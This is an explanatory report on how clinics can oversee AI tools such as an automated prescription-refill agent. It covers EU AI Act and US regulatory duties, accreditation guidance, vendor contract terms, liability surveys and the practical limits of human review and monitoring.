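The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, divides responsibility between the *provider* of an AI system, usually the vendor, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), says that many diagnostic, decision-support and triage tools are likely to fall into this class, which does not include appointment scheduling.

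If the refill tool were high-risk, the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page would require the clinic to:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the tool, and if using it as instructed may create a risk, suspend it and tell the vendor or distributor and the national authority without undue delay
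- report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them

The clinic that suspended its refill tool after a faulty update would therefore also have had to notify the national authority. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues.

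The clinic also needs evidence that it does these things. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns smaller companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. They need to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A clinic with a hazard log and written rules for stopping the tool already has most of this evidence.

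The duty to keep logs has two weaknesses. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the clinic does not control them. Article 16 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*) requires the vendor to keep them, but Article 26 gives the clinic no right to read them. The six-month retention period is also short, because a patient may sue years later.

For health care, Article 27 of the Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights only for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. Only public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must carry it out. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device needs no such assessment unless it also has a listed use. Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to assess every high-risk system, which is more than the law requires.

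### Oversight that the vendor designs

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the vendor can build them into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The refill tool's vendor could build in a hold on every renewal. It could instead write in the instructions that a prescriber must review each one, and the clinic would have to comply because Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions. Those reviews would take almost 17 hours of work a week, so the clinic should read the instructions before it buys the tool.

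The vendor must also enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Reviewers must be able to override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

These rules do not guarantee that the clinic can review the tool's actions before they take effect. A refill tool that sent every renewal immediately might satisfy Article 14 if it had a readable log, a cancel function and an off-switch, although a regulator could decide that so much autonomy requires stronger safeguards. The article requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain remote biometric identifications, but it has no similar rule for medicine.

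Article 26 lets the clinic organise its own staff and activities when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures. The clinic can therefore decide who reviews renewals and how much time the reviewers get. It can also add its own checks, as long as they do not conflict with the vendor's instructions.

### Changes that make the clinic the provider

A clinic that changes a tool too much takes on the vendor's legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen:

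- *Rebranding.* The clinic puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, for instance by presenting the refill tool to patients as its own assistant. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- *Substantial modification.* The clinic makes a major change to a high-risk system, such as retraining it on local patients, and the system remains high-risk.
- *A new purpose.* The clinic uses a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it so, for example by having a general-purpose chatbot decide which emergency patients to see first.

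The clinic would then need a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a CE mark, which few clinics could manage. The original vendor would have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Ordinary deployers would also benefit from knowing the failure modes, but Article 25 requires the vendor to disclose them only to new providers.

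Adding a review step should rarely count as a substantial modification, which is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If staff sort requests before the refill tool reads them, or check its renewals afterwards, the software stays the same. It is less clear whether setting up a draft-only account counts if the instructions do not mention one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that EU guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June. A clinic can avoid the question by having the vendor add draft-only use to the instructions.

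Hospitals that build their own agents on a platform such as Epic's should be more careful. If a department starts using an agent to summarise records and later has it recommend treatment, it may have given the agent a new purpose without consulting the legal department.

### Deferred dates

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

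- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in Annex III
- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which include medical devices, as the law firm CMS confirms

The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 14, 25 and 26. Dennstädt and colleagues' guide, published in June, still gives the old deadline of August 2026. It cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

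Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). For the refill clinic, this could mean showing prescribers examples of errors the tool has made.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The AI Act's requirements currently apply to them directly, according to Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI instead. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive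 medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices. Its position is not law, but it makes the removal of human oversight from the rules unlikely.

### Tools the FDA reviews and tools it does not

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before sale. It does not regulate the practice of medicine (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, *The Clinician's Veto*, 2026), so it does not tell a clinic how to supervise a tool.

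The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for them. The FDA issued new guidance on this exemption in January 2026. LaRocco and colleagues report that it draws a clearer line between device and non-device software, and that autonomous agents fall under FDA regulation.

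| Tool | FDA review before sale |
|---|---|
| Retinal screening software that issues a result by itself | Yes |
| Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans | Yes |
| Decision support whose basis a clinician can check | Often none |
| AI scribe or inbox summariser | Usually none |
| Agent that renews prescriptions by itself | Under FDA regulation, but LaRocco and colleagues know of none that it has cleared |

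The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can check a recommendation will do so, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. The physicians who edited message drafts caught about a third of the errors.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends some of the state's own licensing rules, but a state cannot waive federal device law, so Utah's pilots do not settle the federal question.

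The clinic may be the first outside body to test a tool that has not had FDA review. *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026) makes this point about scribes and administrative summarisers. Federal rules on certified record systems will not make up for the missing review either, because the government has dropped the model-card requirement.

If a product does have clearance, Chauhan advises looking it up in the FDA's public list and comparing the approved indications for use with the marketing material word for word. The indications affect how much review a clinic needs. If the FDA cleared software to alert radiologists who still read every scan, the clearance is not evidence of how safe the software would be reading scans alone. Chauhan also recommends asking for the *predetermined change control plan*, which defines the updates a manufacturer may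 make without a new submission. A clinic can use it to decide which updates to test most carefully.

### State laws that require or reward review

Some states have their own rules on human review. Since 2025, California has required AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. A clinic can leave both out if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not set a minimum time or a standard of accuracy for the review, so a provider could read a draft, miss a warning sign of a blood clot and send it without the disclaimer. The patient would then have less reason to question the advice.

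Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they follow the state medical board's standards when reviewing the records it creates. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Utah's draft law defines review much more strictly and would exclude review by a clinician who is overloaded or lacks the information to judge the output. A clinic that meets this definition would probably satisfy the other two states' review requirements.

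### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals. In September 2025, it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* summarises its seven elements:

1. policies and governance structures
2. patient privacy and transparency
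3. data security
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

The guidance covers scribes and scheduling software as well as diagnostic tools, so it reaches many products that the FDA does not review. It is not binding, but hospitals can cite it in negotiations. It advises them to ask vendors for validation evidence and, where possible, for help with testing on a representative local sample. It also recommends that, before signing, they discuss who will monitor the tool. The vendor audits it mentions cover data handling, so a hospital that also wants to audit the tool's accuracy has to negotiate that separately.

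The fifth element could help identify rare failures. A clinic that sees a dangerous error once may take it for chance, but an independent patient safety organisation that receives reports of the same error from five clinics can recognise a pattern.

In 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, and CHAI published detailed playbooks. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight topics in the playbooks, including assessing risk, managing a tool over its lifetime and managing outside suppliers. More than 100 healthcare organisations contributed.

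The certification assesses the organisation and does not evaluate individual products or establish which uses are appropriate (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026). A certified hospital may still use a poor tool, and a vendor cannot cite its customers' certificates as evidence that its software works.

Hospitals have considerable freedom in how they meet the standards. In an interview with Healthcare Dive, Joint Commission officials said that a hospital needs some kind of register of its AI products and has to track changes to them. They had considered prescribing who should sit on the governance body, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a very small hospital may also do maintenance work. This flexibility makes certification feasible for rural hospitals, but patients can't learn from a certificate alone whether reviewers have two minutes or ten seconds for each output.

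The programme is for hospitals and health systems, so an independent practice would mainly use the playbooks. It could start with a one-page register of each tool's version, owner, permissions and last audit date.

### Contract terms that make oversight possible

The contract can give the clinic what neither law nor accreditation provides. The refill clinic would want these terms, with time limits that it could negotiate:

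| Term | What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The input, raw output and model version for every renewal, for at least three years | Audits, and a full account of one patient's case |
| Notice of updates | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions, safeguards or sources, with test results | A rerun of the reference set before the change |
| Right to delay a version | Use of the old version for 60 days after the notice period | Time to have dangerous new errors fixed |
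| Configurable approval | A draft-only mode that the vendor supports and retests after updates | A review gate for high-risk medicines |
| Incident sharing | A warning within two working days if any customer finds a dangerous failure | A search for the same failure in the clinic's own log |
| Suspension without penalty | An off-switch that the clinic controls, and no fees during a safety suspension | A decision to stop that does not depend on the budget |
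| Indemnity | Payment by the vendor for claims that its software's faults cause | Less financial risk for the clinic |

Chauhan recommends several of these terms, including advance notice with validation data and the option to stay on a stable version. He wants practices to be able to cut off the software within a few hours without filing a support ticket, and to reconstruct the prompt, output, model version and clinical context of a patient's case three years later.

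The right to delay an update has limits, because the company that supplies the underlying model may retire that model, and the clinic should not refuse an urgent security fix.

Dennstädt and colleagues show how such terms would work at a fictional cancer centre. Its contract requires the vendor to explain the cause of any high-priority incident within 48 hours. The centre installs a new version only after its technical lead has read the validation report. Before first use, staff test the software on 100 past cases. That is enough to expose a broken data connection, but even if all 100 cases are error-free, the true error rate could still be up to 3%.

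Being able to suspend the refill tool without penalty affects safety as well as cost. If the tool is off for three weeks, the clinic needs about 63 extra hours of staff time. If the clinic also has to pay the vendor for a minimum number of renewals, the medical director has a financial reason to restart the tool before testing it properly.

Some contracts cap the vendor's indemnity at a year's fees, which may be a small fraction of a claim for a serious bleed. A worse clause would exclude any error that a clinician should have noticed. In draft-only mode, a prescriber approves every renewal, so the vendor could use that exclusion against almost every claim. Chauhan also warns about companies that sell a product as a clinical assistant while the contract describes it as informational only. He regards this as a sign that the vendor's lawyers have decided where malpractice liability should fall.

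Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their own suppliers on information and technical access, but it does not require the same between a provider and a deployer such as a clinic.

### The bargaining power of a small practice

A small practice can rarely negotiate all seven terms. Chauhan, who has been a family physician and an operating executive, argues that independent practices face the same legal and clinical risks as large hospital systems but lack their technical staff. He advises them to reject a vendor that refuses to show validation data or put its commitments in writing, because they lose their leverage once they sign. Chauhan leads an institute for healthcare AI, and his opinion piece offers no evidence on how often vendors agree to such terms.

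His advice works if another vendor will accept the terms. If none will, the practice has to decide which terms matter most. Access to logs and a working off-switch should come first, because the practice can partly replace the other terms on its own but can't replace a missing log. For example, it can detect an unannounced update if the logs show version numbers, and it may be able to set up a draft-only account without the vendor.

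The practice can also buy through a purchasing group or use the contract of a larger hospital whose record system it shares. With a three-month contract, it can negotiate again after its own trial and show the vendor actual errors. If the vendor still refuses a term, the practice should record the refusal in its hazard log. If the vendor won't give notice of updates, for example, the practice would have to audit more renewals all year instead of only after each new version.

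### Who answers for an error

Vendors, clinics and reviewers may disagree about who is responsible when a wrong output harms a patient. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers online about this. Three quarters were physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Most came from one university-associated hospital system, and the researchers expect that people with negative views were somewhat more likely to respond.

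Few respondents supported AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with complex conditions. Support was 5% or lower for high-risk refills and all new prescriptions. Most respondents (67.4%) would permit AI to prescribe only if its confidence scores matched its actual accuracy and it passed cases to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold.

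They were also suspicious of escalation based on unreliable confidence scores. On a five-point scale where 3 meant as safe as an AI with no escalation, they rated a system with unreliable scores 2.06 on average and one with reliable scores 3.71.

The survey then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had newly prescribed. Respondents rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient each were. In two versions, the AI acted without reporting its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with the AI and documented why.

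On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four versions. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed with it anyway. But this comparison understates how responsible respondents held clinicians, because it averages them with patients, who always received the lowest rating. LaRocco and colleagues note in their chart of the individual ratings that organisations no longer stood out in the versions where the AI referred the case.

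The AI's confidence mattered less. Clinicians who had agreed with a highly confident AI were rated only 0.16 points lower than those who had agreed with an unsure one. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that prescribers accept liability when a system lets them make an informed decision, but acknowledge that they tested this only indirectly. The main worry in written comments was that clinicians would be blamed by default for the AI's mistakes, and some commenters said they would refuse to use AI on those terms.

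These are the opinions of people who could be sued, and a court might decide differently. Still, the opinions suggest that a review gate moves some responsibility from the vendor to the reviewer. At the refill clinic, prescribers who review all 500 renewals and catch 60% of the errors will sign 4 wrong ones a week. The clinic's hazard log could help them in court by showing that the clinic measured and limited the risk, but it could also hurt them by proving that the clinic knew to expect those errors.

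Before turning on the review queue, the clinic should ask its malpractice insurer in writing whether the policy covers renewals that the tool drafted and a prescriber approved. It should also ask about renewals the tool issued without review, since the policy may treat them differently.

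## What added review and monitoring cannot repair

Even if a clinic won every contract term it asked for, review and monitoring would leave some problems unsolved. Some harm happens before anyone can check the tool's output, only the vendor can repair the model, and careful review uses up the time the tool was meant to save. Several critics argue that human review often fails to protect anyone.

### Harm before anyone looks

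Reviewing transcripts cannot stop an AI phone agent's mistake from reaching the caller, because the caller hears the advice before a nurse can open the transcript. For example, the agent might tell a caller with chest pain to wait until Monday.

A clinic can limit such a tool to tasks in which a mistake does little harm. Utah took this approach with Nolla Health, whose app began issuing acne prescriptions in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the app may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after release, and then samples at least 10% each month. Weekly review might leave a patient using the wrong cream for a week, which would most likely cause redness or peeling, but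 it would be far too slow for a blood thinner.

Reviewers also see only what the tool collected. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News that patients may mention a headache or a rash when they come in for a renewal, and a clinician then judges whether the medicine is the cause. If the refill tool has no question about new symptoms, the request will look complete to the prescriber who reads the log. The clinic could phone 20 patients a month and ask them directly, to estimate roughly how often the tool misses new symptoms.

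### A model that only the vendor can repair

If the refill tool treats stopped medicines as current, the clinic can hold its renewals, send some patients to staff or switch it off, but it cannot change how the tool reads a medication list. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly argues that doctors who examine the bowel with AI assistance should not be made solely responsible, because they cannot inspect the training data, modify an update or detect drift by themselves. Yet in a survey the paper cites, 92.3% of patients considered a doctor's oversight of the AI necessary, so patients may be counting on more control than their doctors have.

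The model can also change after the clinic has approved it. In *When is AI “just another innovation”?*, Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026) compare AI with other hospital innovations, such as falls-prevention programmes. Hospitals adapt those programmes too, but they can usually specify the core in advance, whereas the vendor of an AI tool may alter its core. TechTarget reports a related concern about Utah's refill pilot from the health policy scholar Michelle Mello, who worries that once a system is in place, its vendor may be able to make significant changes without the scrutiny the system faced at the start.

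Still, a clinic can avoid many errors by changing only how it uses a tool. Having staff handle requests from patients with kidney disease would remove 4 of the refill tool's 10 weekly errors, because those errors fall in a group that staff can identify beforehand. If the other 6 are scattered across the remaining 450 requests, no such rule will isolate them, and the clinic has to wait for the vendor to improve the model.

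### Facts that local testing cannot supply

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, discusses a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital where its developers built it and failed at others. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains that the model had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Another hospital could discover the poor results by running the software on its own X-rays, but it would struggle to find the cause without access to the model and its training data.

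A clinic also can't learn much about small groups of patients from its own tests. If it sees few patients from a minority group, it would need the vendor's results, or those of many other clinics, to learn how often the tool fails for those patients. Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

### Review that uses up the time saved

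The refill clinic spends 25 hours a week handling 500 renewals by hand. If prescribers review every renewal the tool drafts and audit 50 afterwards, they spend almost 21 hours, so the tool saves about 4 hours, not counting its price. If they review only 140, they save about 16 hours, but about 7 of the 10 wrong renewals go out unread.

Price described the same problem in an interview with Michigan Law. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work is of little use to a clinic without an ophthalmologist if an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer. This is less of a problem for a tool that drafts work for staff the clinic already has, because checking a draft can be faster than writing one.

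Leaders of two large American health systems doubt that their staff can do this much checking. Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information and digital officer, told a conference that keeping a person in the loop is not always feasible or necessary, and that physicians will not check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli, Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, said that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough of them. These remarks are not measurements, but both men help run such systems and might have been expected to offer more reassurance.

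*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, the Becker's Hospital Review report on the discussion, also describes the work that follows a correct output. If software finds possible heart disease on thousands of scans, those patients need ultrasounds and appointments. Pfeffer wants hospitals to calculate this demand before they launch a tool. The refill clinic could do the same for escalations. If its tool escalated 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, staff would have to handle 140 a week, which would take about 7 hours at three minutes each.

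### Arguments against relying on clinicians

In the *Lancet* Viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human review of medical AI offers more symbolic reassurance than real protection. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly, and AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A lone reviewer is also likely to miss harms to people who face several disadvantages at once.

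Suppose the refill tool often misreads messages from older patients who write in a second language. A prescriber who sees one renewal at a time cannot tell that this group's error rate is four times the average. Reading each renewal more carefully would not help much, but an audit that samples the group separately could reveal the difference.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input among others in clinical deliberation, communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy AI to bear more of the liability. A clinic could give patients a say in when to suspend a tool, but it cannot change liability law.

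*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) focuses on liability. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to document their reasons, reassure the patient and face possible liability if the nodule proves cancerous. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

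The example also suggests that reviewers may agree too readily because agreeing takes less work and feels safer. The refill clinic can make a refusal as quick to record as an approval. It can also promise to back prescribers who refuse for a stated reason, but it cannot promise that a court will back them.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay co-written by the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. It argues that when AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, people who try to correct the AI are likely to make its results worse.

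The refill clinic's figures show how this could happen. Full review there does more harm than good once prescribers wrongly change more than 1.2% of correct renewals. If the vendor cut the tool's error rate from 2% to 0.5% and the catch rate stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 0.3%. A clinic with a better tool therefore needs more accurate reviewers or fewer of them.

But the essay does not establish that any particular product has reached this point. The physician Vinay Prasad calls it "foundationally weak" and objects to how heavily it relies on six vignettes, though his blog post is scornful of forecasts in general. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat people who use AI, but adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. John Whyte, who heads the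 American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", which is an opinion rather than evidence. A clinic can test whether its own tool has reached this point by comparing the error rates of the tool alone, its staff alone, and the two together.

Price's proposals are more practical. For now, he wants hospitals to define exactly what they expect of the clinician, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from verifying that it is correct. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples of its work once it is in use. Testing the tool alone would give buyers the error rate they need. But random checks would not stop an individual wrong renewal, so this approach suits tools whose errors are rare or mild enough to tolerate until the next check.

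### Review that does catch errors

Most of these critics describe review by busy people who have little to compare the output against. The transcriptionists who could replay the recording removed 91% of the serious errors in dictated notes, so it is hard to call their review symbolic.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) likewise says that human review is a sufficient safeguard only if people with the relevant expertise have power at the right points in the system. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions define these conditions explicitly, including how reviewers document their decisions. If the refill clinic cannot define them, it should assume that its reviewers will catch none of the tool's errors.

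Even good review burdens the reviewers. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), which draws on workshops and observation in hospitals, finds that the emphasis on ethical AI strains physicians by requiring continuous training in digital literacy. A clinic that wants better reviewers therefore has to reduce their other work.

### Errors that many clinics share

Suppose 200 clinics the size of the refill clinic use the same tool, and a certain combination of medicines causes it to make a dangerous dosing error once in 50,000 renewals. With 26,000 renewals a year at each clinic, the error would occur about once every two years at any one clinic and about 104 times a year across all 200. Even if staff recognised and reported only 1 in 20 cases, a shared registry would receive about five similar reports a year.

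In pooled imaging data, Rohren and colleagues found a link between false alarms and one manufacturer's scanners. A practice that owned only those scanners would have had nothing to compare them with.

There is less evidence for the shared incident reports that the Joint Commission recommends. Published cases of a registry of these reports exposing a shared AI error are hard to find. A registry also receives only the errors that somebody noticed, and it cannot match them unless each report names the product and version.

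Clinics could also pool their audits. If each of the 200 checked 10 random renewals a week, they would have 2,000 results a week. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 6% everywhere, they could detect the rise within a day or so, whereas a single clinic would need about nine weeks. The pooled audits would be poor at finding the dangerous dose, since 104,000 audited renewals a year would include only about two examples, so the clinics would still need reports from staff and patients to find it.

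The vendor may already hold every customer's logs and could look for such patterns itself. The clinics may never hear of them unless the contract requires the vendor to share what it finds.

### The cost for small hospitals

In the same *JAMA* article, published in January 2026, Palmieri and colleagues warn that many hospitals cannot afford the recommended checks. Nearly two thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44% had tested for bias on their own data. Palmieri and colleagues expect smaller hospitals to buy finished products and trust the vendor's assurances.

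In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Cohen says people at major hospital systems told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. This figure is second-hand and has no breakdown or separate amount for monitoring, so it is a poor guide to what a small practice would pay for a narrow tool.

The refill clinic's own checks would cost far less. If an hour of a prescriber's time costs $150, auditing 50 renewals a week would cost about $32,500 a year, and auditing 10 a week about $6,500. Reviewing all 500 before release would cost about $130,000. The clinic could probably afford the smaller audit, but it would also have to pay to audit every other AI tool it used.

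Hospitals also duplicate much of this work. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $300,000 vetting the same algorithm, they would spend $300 million in total, partly to answer the same questions. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals can rely on state licences instead of assessing every physician's competence from scratch. No agency provides an equivalent for AI. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed private laboratories to test algorithms for everyone, a plan the Biden administration supported and the Trump administration opposes. Critics worry that a coalition with so much industry involvement could entrench the dominant vendors.

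Central testing would shorten the clinic's list of things to check without replacing all local work. A national laboratory could measure how often the refill tool chooses a wrong dose, but its tests would not show that this clinic's kidney results arrive as scanned letters. Cohen fears that without central testing, AI will be available mainly to patients of rich hospitals, although it might do the most good in poorer ones.

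### Refusing tools that nobody can override

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) proposes that buyers of autonomous diagnostic tools in sub-Saharan Africa ask whether a patient or clinician can prevent unreviewed output from taking clinical effect. If neither can, the product fails this test, however accurate it is.

An off-switch alone does not satisfy this rule. Dennstädt and colleagues say that overseers under the EU AI Act must have the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system, but switching off the refill tool does not undo a renewal it sent a minute ago. The rule is attractive because a buyer can apply it before signing a contract, without waiting for new laws.

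The advice to give up a tool is harder to apply where the alternative is no care. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, software that reads chest X-rays and can work where no trained reader is present. In an early validation, the software scored 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis, and the software flags 17 of them. The programme sends the other 3 home. Without the software or anyone else to read the X-rays, it could send all 20 home.

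But the rule requires a route to human review, not a radiologist for every X-ray. A health worker can override the software if they can order a laboratory test for a patient who keeps coughing despite a negative result. Patients the software flags can also have a laboratory test before treatment starts. Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses and want research on whether override is feasible in poorly resourced facilities. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that where clinicians have very large patient loads, oversight that depends on someone always being available is unrealistic and may even add risk.

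The rule therefore works best as a strong presumption. A buyer should refuse a tool whose output nobody can stop, unless patients would clearly be worse off without it. The buyer also has to check that patients would otherwise get no care, since a remote radiologist or a visiting pharmacist might be available. Patients need this check too. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* observes that a right to refuse AI means something only if a reasonable alternative exists.

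### Sorting the refill tool's hazards

The clinic can reduce a hazard if staff can stop the error before it reaches the patient or keep the patients most at risk away from the tool. Otherwise, the clinic has to ask whether it would find out about the error and whether the harm in the meantime would be tolerable.

| Hazard | What the clinic can do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Too high a dose of a blood thinner because a kidney result is in a scanned letter | Hold these renewals for a prescriber and send patients with kidney disease to staff | Reduce |
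| Renewal of medicines a hospital has stopped, after an update | Audit, suspend the tool and correct past renewals | Reduce |
| Wrong renewals of low-risk medicines that nobody reads | Estimate their number from a random audit | Observe |
| A new symptom that the tool never asks about | Phone a sample of patients | Observe; for high-risk medicines, have staff ask |
| A dangerous error once in 50,000 renewals | Report any case to the vendor and a shared registry | Observe |
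| High-risk renewals that the vendor's servers send at once and the clinic cannot divert | Nothing before the prescription goes out | Refuse |
| Renewals that leave no log | Nothing | Refuse |

A hazard that the clinic can only observe may still become a reason to stop using the tool for some tasks. If the audit finds that wrong renewals of low-risk medicines have tripled, staff have to start reviewing all renewals of those medicines or stop using the tool for them.

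Whether to refuse the tool depends on what would replace it. Without a way to hold or divert renewals of blood thinners, the clinic would expect a serious bleed every 2.6 years, a rate its policy forbids. In that case it should refuse the tool, because its prescribers can do the work by hand.

A remote clinic that has lost its only prescriber might decide differently. Suppose it gets the same 1,040 requests a year for blood thinners, a tenth of those prescriptions would lapse without the tool, and 1 lapse in 50 leads to a stroke. Lapses would then cause about two strokes a year, compared with 0.4 serious bleeds from the tool's errors. On these invented figures, the tool is the better choice until the clinic can find a pharmacist or a remote prescriber to take over the blood thinners.
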